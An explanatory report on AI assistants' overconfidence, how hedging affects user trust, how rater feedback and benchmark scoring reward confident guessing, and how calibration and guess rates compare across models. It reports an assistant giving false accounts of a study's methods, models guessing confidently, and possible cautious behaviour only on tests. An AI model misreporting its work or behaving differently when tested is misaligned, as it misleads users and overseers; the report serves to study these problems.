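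A user who is warned that an answer is doubtful doesn't learn which other answer is right. Outside the laboratory, the user can look elsewhere or put off the decision, so hedging may be more useful there than in this experiment.

### Whether hedging changes what people do

The way an AI words its uncertainty can matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when these began "I'm not sure, but". The phrase "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective. Gaertig and Simmons drew a similar contrast between advisors who doubt themselves and advisors who describe an uncertain event.

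Labels that show a model's confidence seem to have only a small effect on how accurate people think its answers are. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some screenshots marked the answer as high or low confidence, for example with "85%" or "30%". On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62.

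Whether an answer was correct made about as little difference to these readers as its confidence label did, at 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones. The incorrect answers included advice to water a snake plant every day.

Participants then learned whether the chatbot had been right. On a five-point scale, average trust rose by 0.45 if it had been right and fell by 1.42 if it had been wrong. Warren and colleagues report that confident errors caused the sharpest falls, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. However, participants had also trusted the chatbot somewhat more to begin with when it answered confidently, so the larger fall doesn't show that they ended up trusting a confident, mistaken chatbot less than a hesitant, mistaken one. Sah and colleagues did find that pattern with human advisors.

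People disagree about what a confidence label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who variously took "85%" to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already verified the answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Users who read the label this way will check answers less when the chatbot expresses more confidence.

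Hedges can improve decisions when they appear on wrong answers. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers added hedges to every wrong answer and no correct ones. People accepted 34% of the wrong answers with hedges, compared with 59% without them, and their acceptance of correct answers did not change significantly.

No real assistant knows exactly which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers let the model's own uncertainty decide where to hedge, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong answers and 31% on correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the wrong answers and 37 points on the correct ones. For every 100 hedges, the numbers of answers that people no longer accepted would be

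wrong answers: 69 × 0.16 ≈ 11

correct answers: 31 × 0.37 ≈ 11

The hedges would therefore have turned people away from as many correct answers as wrong ones. These estimates are rough, because the drop on wrong answers was not statistically significant, but they suggest why a developer might hesitate to add hedges. Users would benefit only if accepting a wrong answer harmed them more than rejecting a correct one, as it might with questions about medication.

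More detail about uncertainty doesn't always make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Participants saw either no information about uncertainty or a display of it for the whole answer, each reasoning step, or each word, with doubtful words shaded red. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Perhaps an answer seems more expert when its weak points are marked, as Palmeira and Heath's human advisors did when their confidence varied. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made people search the web and open links less often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

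*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compares reactions to correct answers, invented answers and refusals. Participants thought the AI sounded more confident when it invented an answer than when it refused. They also thought an AI that sometimes refused sounded no more confident in its definite answers than one that always answered. In principle, an assistant's answers should be more believable if it declines when it doesn't know. Participants don't seem to have made that inference, though this comparison concerns how confident the AI seemed, not whether people followed it.

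### Assistants that keep being wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how an assistant's past mistakes affect its influence. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, such as whether a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth of the same size would be smoother. They also rated their confidence. The researchers wanted hard questions, and people in a preliminary test got only 47% right.

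Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant by text message and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, and allowed it to make false claims. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers mainly measured how many people switched to its answer.

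The first two experiments used students and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 never did. Experiment 3, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random, and its fifth question was the one the participant had most confidently answered correctly. The table shows how many people the assistant persuaded on the fifth question after a conversation.

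| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students in Experiment 1 did rely less on an assistant that had misled them, but 61% still took its advice after four mistakes in a row. Some of them might have switched anyway, because they were so unsure of their own answers. If *c* is a participant's confidence from 0 to 1, Jones and colleagues put the chance of switching without any persuasion at

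(1 − *c*) ÷ 2

With average confidence at 21%, this comes to about 40%, so the discredited assistant still had considerable influence. Students knew it was unreliable, rating it 2.5 out of 7. They could even have benefited from its record. When there are only two options, an advisor who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the client can choose the other option.

In Experiment 2, the assistant's record made no difference when students received no feedback. Yet they had resisted some of its false claims on the early questions, where they had stronger opinions. Among students who disagreed with the assistant on those questions, it persuaded 83% when it was always right and 53% when it was always wrong. The students still trusted the same assistant on a later question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before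 they conclude that the assistant is unreliable, and not just one of its answers.

Jones and colleagues' design also removed a clue that people normally have, which is how often an advisor agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants seem to have judged advisors partly by this clue. In Jones and colleagues' study, every participant had been right on two of the four early questions, and the assistant agreed with every participant on two of the four, so participants could not use agreement to judge whether it was reliable. People who ask an assistant about subjects they know well would have more evidence of its reliability.

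### Talking people out of correct answers

The two comparisons in the abstract, 67% against 21% and 48% against 38%, come from the conversations in Experiment 3. Participants had been, on average, 95% sure of their correct answer to the fifth question. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded gave up a correct belief.

It was reasonable to defer to an assistant that had been right four times out of four. When participants gave an answer with at least 90% confidence, they were wrong 45% of the time, so the assistant's record was better evidence than their own certainty. The 67% shows how much influence a good record can give an assistant that then misleads people. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show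 that errors made the assistant more persuasive.

About half of the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only the message "The correct answer is", followed by the assistant's choice. These messages persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. Although the messages expressed no doubt, they were much less effective than an argument, even a false one. Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them judge the answer. A fluent explanation may make an assistant more persuasive, as a firm voice does for a human advisor.

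Across the experiments, flattery early in a conversation was associated with more persuasion, though the researchers did not assign it at random. In the first three experiments, people who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in the subject were not.

### AI advisors compared with other participants

Experiment 4 replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and compared it with human advisors. The participants were American adults recruited online, and 263 of them received advice, always with feedback. They agreed with the AI after 83% of conversations and with human advisors after 65%. These figures include conversations in which the advisor had supported the participant's original answer, so the gap is clearer in those where the advisor had disagreed with it.

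| Persuaded after a disagreement | AI advisor | Human advisor |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 83% | 50% |
| Fifth question, advisor always right before | 90% | 51% |
| Fifth question, advisor right half the time before | 55% | 45% |

The AI had most of its influence from the start. A perfect record increased that influence only a little, but a mixed record greatly reduced it. Human advisors' influence changed much less, and the difference in influence between a perfect and a mixed record was not statistically significant.

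The human advisors were other participants with no special knowledge, and the researchers often made them argue against the answer they had first chosen. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they defended a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 is more persuasive than an amateur on science puzzles, but a physicist might have done much better. It also doesn't show that people prefer an advisor because it is a machine. The researchers called both kinds of advisor "an advisor", although 94% of the people who talked to the AI recognized that it was an AI.

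None of these experiments varied how confident the assistant sounded, so they can't show whether a more hesitant assistant would have persuaded fewer people or kept more trust after the same mistakes. Sah and colleagues varied both confidence and accuracy, but the AI experiments have not yet done this over repeated conversations.

The percentages are also a poor estimate of how often ordinary assistants mislead people. Developers don't normally instruct an assistant to defend a false answer, and few assistants are wrong four times in a row. Participants earned nothing for being right, had only five short conversations, and faced questions the researchers had chosen to be hard. The finding most likely to apply to ordinary assistants is the contrast between feedback and no feedback, which appeared in separate experiments and again under random assignment. But Jones and colleagues withheld feedback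 only from students at one American university.

### How often users check

If users need feedback to lose trust in a bad assistant, it matters how often they check its answers themselves. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 14 said they always verified its answers and 39 said they never did. The remaining 95% or so said they did some of the time. The most common methods included searching online and reading the sources the chatbot provided. People may overstate how often they check, and "some of the time" could mean one answer in two or one in fifty.

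*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) provides more direct evidence from about 98,000 saved conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. After an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies. In the rest, they carried on without visible objection.

This figure could be too high or too low for ordinary use. It leaves out people who search the web in another window, but also people who read an answer, believe it and close the chat. The users had shared their conversations publicly or agreed to their collection, so they may not be typical. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is a weak check, since the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

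Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the tenth with the most questioning challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps partly because someone who runs code and sees it crash gets the kind of feedback that Jones and colleagues' students needed.

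Sah and colleagues found that people bought more feedback when a human advisor sounded hesitant. Biswas and Lin found a similar but much weaker pattern with AI assistants. When an answer contained hedges, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who accepted the answer was about 10% higher. This is only a correlation, and assistants may hedge more on questions where people would have asked for support anyway.

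Many answers also gave users little to check. A program that searched for phrases invoking research, experts or other authorities found them in 32% of answers, although perhaps a third of these matches were false alarms. Only 1.3% of the saved answers contained a web address. Users may therefore think an answer is based on evidence without being able to look at any.

These studies count how often people check, but the number of errors they find matters more for an advice market. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, for example, firms stop checking AI answers if users miss too many mistakes. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, came closer to measuring how many errors people find. They asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and offered them advice written by GPT-4. The researchers had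 secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice.

Participants asked for the advice on 81% of the events. The step that the advice left out appeared in 15% of the plans by people who had seen the advice and 30% of the plans by people who had declined it. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who declined may have been better planners. An omission is also harder to notice than a false statement. The advice did help in other ways, since plans written with it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it.

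People who had asked for the advice tended to become more confident in the AI after finishing a plan, even though most had failed to replace the missing step. In a second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would receive advice. Those who did became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

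## How training, testing and purchase select among AI assistants

When people overlook an assistant's mistakes, they can affect later models as well as their own decisions, because developers use people's judgments of answers to train those models. These judgments are part of commercial selection, in which users, buyers and developers keep some AI assistants or behaviors and drop others. Selection starts in training, where developers adjust a model toward answers that score well. It continues when developers and outside firms test the model, and when people decide what to buy or keep using.

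### How raters' preferences shape a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use AI models in place of some raters.

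Raters face the same difficulty as clients. Someone comparing two answers about tax law may not know which is right, and may choose the one that sounds surer. Reward models usually assume that

odds of preferring answer A to answer B = exp(score of A − score of B)

Suppose raters prefer the surer wording in two thirds of comparisons between equally accurate answers, about the same majority that preferred Price and Stone's overconfident advisor. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the surer wording scores 0.69 points higher. The developer maximizes the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, the best the assistant can do is to use the surer wording with odds of

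original odds × 2^(1/*β*)

An assistant that originally used both wordings equally often would use the more confident one 67% of the time if *β* is 1, 80% if it is 0.5, and 97% if it is 0.2. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the assistant to use that wording almost every time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the change may be smaller.

Raters who notice mistakes push the other way, but they have to notice most of them. Suppose the answer is wrong 40% of the time in either wording, and raters who spot the error prefer the hesitant version in 80% of comparisons. If they spot half of the errors, they will still prefer the surer version in

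0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 57%

of all comparisons. Hesitant wording wins only if they spot about nine errors in ten.

There is some evidence that real reward models are biased toward confident answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often favor such answers whether or not they are correct, and that this makes the resulting assistants overconfident.

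### What tuning does to calibration

Studies since 2022 have found that base models were fairly well calibrated and that later training made their calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked whether this still held for six more recent models whose developers had released both the base and the tuned version. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The researchers grouped each model's probabilities for the answer options, then averaged the gap between those probabilities and how often the options were correct. They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat format that assistants normally use. The table shows averages across the six models.

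| Version | Accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Tuned, without chat format | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Tuned, with chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Tuning made the models about five points more accurate but more than tripled their calibration error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement. The results varied widely, though. Calibration error rose from about 6 points to 11 in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and from 6 to 42 in Gemma 3 4B.

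This comparison can't show how much of the damage comes from raters' preferences, because the tuned models had gone through every stage of later training. Other researchers have tried to separate the stages. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues, which found that training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while reward-based methods produce overconfidence. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that attributed the problem mainly to training on instructions and on AI-written data. Reward-based tuning probably contributes to overconfidence, but it may not be the only cause.

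The chat format also affects how confident an assistant says it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the assistant's own or as the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer was presented as the assistant's. This is another reason why asking an assistant whether it is sure is a weak check. A user may get a more useful reply by presenting the answer as their own and asking for an assessment.

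Developers can also train against overconfidence by asking a model for a probability and scoring it with the Brier rule, under which exaggeration lowers the reward on average. This method requires questions with known answers, which are common in mathematics and trivia but rare in advice about careers or marriages.

### Why many tests reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Many benchmarks count only correct answers, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as an error, while a guess has some chance of earning a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this scoring encourages models to state falsehoods confidently.

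Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines the 40 it doesn't know and scores 60. The second guesses and can expect 10 more correct answers, for a score of 70. A developer choosing between them on this test would release the second, although it gives users 30 wrong answers and the first gives them none.

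Taking away a point for each wrong answer reverses the ranking, because the second model's score falls to 70 − 30 = 40. More generally, if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *w*, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worthwhile only when *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* is positive, which means

*p* > *w* ÷ (1 + *w*)

A penalty of 1 therefore rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggested stating the threshold in the test's instructions, so that the model can adjust how readily it answers.

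Backus and Little's experts guess for a similar reason, since admitting ignorance hurts their reputation as much as an error does. A test designer can solve the problem more easily than the official those experts advise, because the designer sets the score for declining to answer. But penalizing wrong answers only helps if the AI model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is right only half the time when it is 90% confident will still answer when the test sets a 75% confidence threshold, and it will lose points on average.

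### How well calibrated current models are

Don Moore has also tested AI models for overconfidence, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, with Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026). They gave 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked the models how likely each of their answers was to be correct. The models averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

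The models were most overconfident on hard questions. In one test, they estimated how long a person of a given age and sex would live, then gave the chance that the estimate was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well. People show the same pattern, which can arise without vanity. If confidence tracks difficulty only loosely, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

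Newer methods may reduce overconfidence. On the same life-expectancy test, the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%.

Reasoning models can still be overconfident about future events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models from late 2025 on 300 events from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on outcomes such as election results. The events all happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. The instructions explicitly asked for calibrated forecasts. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 82%, and their accuracy from 64% to 69%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, at 4.5 points,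 while GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length, had a gap of almost 15 points.

More recent models also make confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models as financial analysts. The models searched a folder of invented documents to answer 41 questions, and each model tried every question three times. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the models stated their confidence in 167 wrong answers. They were at least 80% confident in 120 of these and less than 50% confident in only 15.

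Those figures come from an automatic grader that sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, for example because of an unfamiliar abbreviation. After provisional corrections to the scoring, the share of wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence fell from 72% to about half. Neither percentage measures calibration directly, because a model that is usually right and usually confident will make most of its mistakes confidently.

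A better measure is how often a model's confident answers are right. In Sánchez's test with irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. On those, it averaged 98% confidence and was right 81% of the time under the original scoring. Claude Fable 5's answers in the same range averaged 94% confidence and were right 89% of the time. Corrected scoring might narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy for both models. The test gave no credit for declining to answer, and no model declined.

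A model can be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. Lee asked six models to match three students' exam answers to the writers' ages. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. Five of the six models were not right more often when they were more confident. The study used only three short texts, so it can't show how common this is, but it shows that a model's stated confidence can be nearly useless for deciding which of its answers to trust.

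### How often leading models guess

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't reveal whether it would admit ignorance in an ordinary answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The guess rate, which the company calls the "hallucination rate", is the number of questions a model answers wrongly as a share of those it answers wrongly, answers only in part or declines. The company also publishes a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and counts declining as zero.

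Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the guess rates for Google's two Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Several other entries in the table, including the guess rate for Claude Fable 5.2, were calculated from the published scores. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, so its share of correct answers must lie between those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

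| Model | Guess rate | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65–79% | about 12–20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

A guess rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of answers are wrong. A model that guesses sensibly can have a high guess rate. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 75% chance of being right on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it will get 90 right and 10 wrong, and its guess rate will be 100%. If it declines the uncertain 40, its guess rate will be zero, but it will give 30 fewer correct answers. Many people would prefer a model that answers everything in this case.

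Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Fable 5.2 gives 21 more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also seven or eight more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does at least two and a half to three times as much harm as a correct one does good. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's example, the low-stakes user would do better with Claude Fable 5.2 and the high-stakes user with Gemini 4 Carbon.

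A low guess rate also doesn't guarantee that an assistant is useful. A small model called LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates on the test, 8%, and a model could reach zero by declining every question.

On the company's overall ranking in November, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed closely by Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. A model can therefore rank near the top with a guess rate of 11% or 59%. Leading AI developers have not all ended up in the same place, unlike the human advisors in the simplified arms race, who all ended up claiming certainty.

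One reason may be that this ranking doesn't reward accuracy alone. It combines nine tests, including the one that penalizes wrong answers, so a developer can raise a model's rank by teaching it more facts or by getting it to guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on an earlier version of the factual test, Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and had a guess rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a guess rate of 51%. Their net scores were 42 and 43, but GPT-6 Astra would have led by 13 points if only correct answers had counted.

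Net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 67 on a version that omits questions most models had learned to answer.

The guess rate does not measure how sure an answer sounds. A model that writes "I think it was 1869, but check" and one that writes "It was 1869" get the same score if the date is wrong, although a user might treat the two answers differently. The rate also depends on the questions and settings. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the earlier version of the test and 4% on the later one. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 4% of such questions at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort.

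### What consumers and businesses can check

Someone choosing an assistant for personal use usually tries a few questions and sees how the answers read. They may then use it for months without learning how many of its answers were wrong. Others choose an assistant because it is free or because their employer has already paid for it.

A business can choose much better by testing assistants on questions from its own work before signing a contract. A short test is enough to show large differences in how often assistants guess. If a company asked two assistants 20 questions that have no answer, such as questions about a law that doesn't exist, one with a 59% guess rate would invent about 12 answers and one with an 11% rate about 2. The company would need many more questions to detect a small difference in accuracy, as it would with human forecasters.

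A company's test of an AI assistant should include hard questions, since models are most overconfident on those. A company that tests only routine questions may find an assistant too modest, then find it overconfident when employees bring it their most difficult cases.

Some tests of professional work already penalize invented claims heavily. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test built with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Work on this test gets no credit if it contains a material falsehood, even if it meets every other requirement. But other professional tests on the same site rank models by graders' preferences. Graders who can't check every figure in two reports may favor the one that sounds more authoritative, and people who rate answers during a model's training might do the same.

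Testing doesn't guarantee that a business will choose the most candid assistant. A firm that wants to replace its telephone helpline may prefer an assistant that answers almost every customer, because each "I don't know" could mean paying a person to take the call. Wall Street firms likewise promoted optimistic analysts even though they could easily check the analysts' accuracy.

How much buyers learn about an assistant's mistakes after the sale depends on the task. Faulty code may crash at once, while a misread lease may never come to light. Even in programming, some wrong answers don't cause a crash. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about existing code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. These omissions produce no error message, so a programmer who doesn't already know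 the missing facts may not notice.

Partial checking can also give false reassurance. Sánchez used Claude Fable 5 to help prepare the paper on the financial-analyst test, and the model gave accurate tables of results but false statements about how the study worked. When Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and challenged them, the model replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." Someone who had checked only the tables would have found nothing wrong, though a single incident can't show how often this happens.

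### Why guess rates don't explain sales

Artificial Analysis publishes guess rates alongside prices and test scores, but without sales or user numbers. Its results therefore show which assistants are available and how they behave, but can't show that confidence drives people's choice of assistant. Availability also varies. According to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026), Google at first gave only selected cybersecurity specialists access to Gemini 4 Carbon, so weak early sales of this relatively cautious model wouldn't show whether buyers disliked its caution.

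Sales figures for freely available models would be hard to interpret too. In Artificial Analysis's October test of AI coding tools, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and Gemini 4 Carbon second. A programmer who chose Claude Opus 5.5 would get the model with the much higher guess rate, but might have chosen it only because it wrote better code. Price, speed and existing contracts also differ between assistants, so a link between guessing and sales could appear even if no buyer cared how confident an answer sounded.

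Users' complaints are also hard to connect with overconfidence. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative, chiefly because the model misunderstood what people wanted it to do, though this is one commentator's impression. At the model's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with", but a model could become nicer to work with by sounding either more or less sure.

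A developer could get much better evidence by randomly assigning users to two versions of the same assistant that differ only in how confident they sound, and seeing which group stays longer. Both groups should include people who learn whether the answers were right, because the calibration hypothesis predicts that they will react differently. Price and Stone's experiments come closer to this design than any comparison of rival products does.

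### How AI sellers differ from human advisors

An AI developer can change how an assistant behaves in every conversation by releasing a new version, whereas a brokerage that wanted more candid advisors would have to persuade or retrain them one by one, and many might slip back into old habits with clients. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a fall of 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

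The rate can rise or fall. GPT-6 Astra's rate on the updated test was 50% in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59% in November. If a developer's reward model scores confident wording higher, every user gets the more confident assistant at once, whereas a client who dislikes one broker's manner can usually find a more modest broker at the same firm.

Outsiders can also examine an AI model far more thoroughly than they can any human advisor. They can ask it thousands of questions in a day, repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, and ask competing models the same questions. Most clients of a financial advisor never see the advice other clients receive, and an advisor is unlikely to take a 6,000-question exam for a prospective client.

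A developer could try to defeat such tests by training a model on the questions, so Artificial Analysis keeps some of its factual questions private. When it introduced the new version of the test in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The scores were almost perfectly correlated, and the average difference was only 0.2 points. This is good evidence that developers had not gained much by training on the public questions, but it can't rule out that models generally behave more cautiously on anything that looks like a test.

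Test results also go out of date faster than a human track record. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days in September, and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. A user who has spent months learning when to distrust an assistant may have to start again with its successor, which might guess more often or about different things. A company can repeat its tests after each release, but few individuals will. They rely mainly on the developer's reputation, which is little help when guess rates can change by 40 points between versions.

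A user also cannot always catch mistakes by asking a second assistant. Sánchez found that models from different developers tended to fail on the same questions. Of the questions that at least one of the six models got wrong, 47% were missed by four or more under the original scoring and 14% under the provisional corrected scoring. The size of the overlap is therefore uncertain, but it makes agreement between two confident assistants less reassuring than agreement between two independent experts would be.
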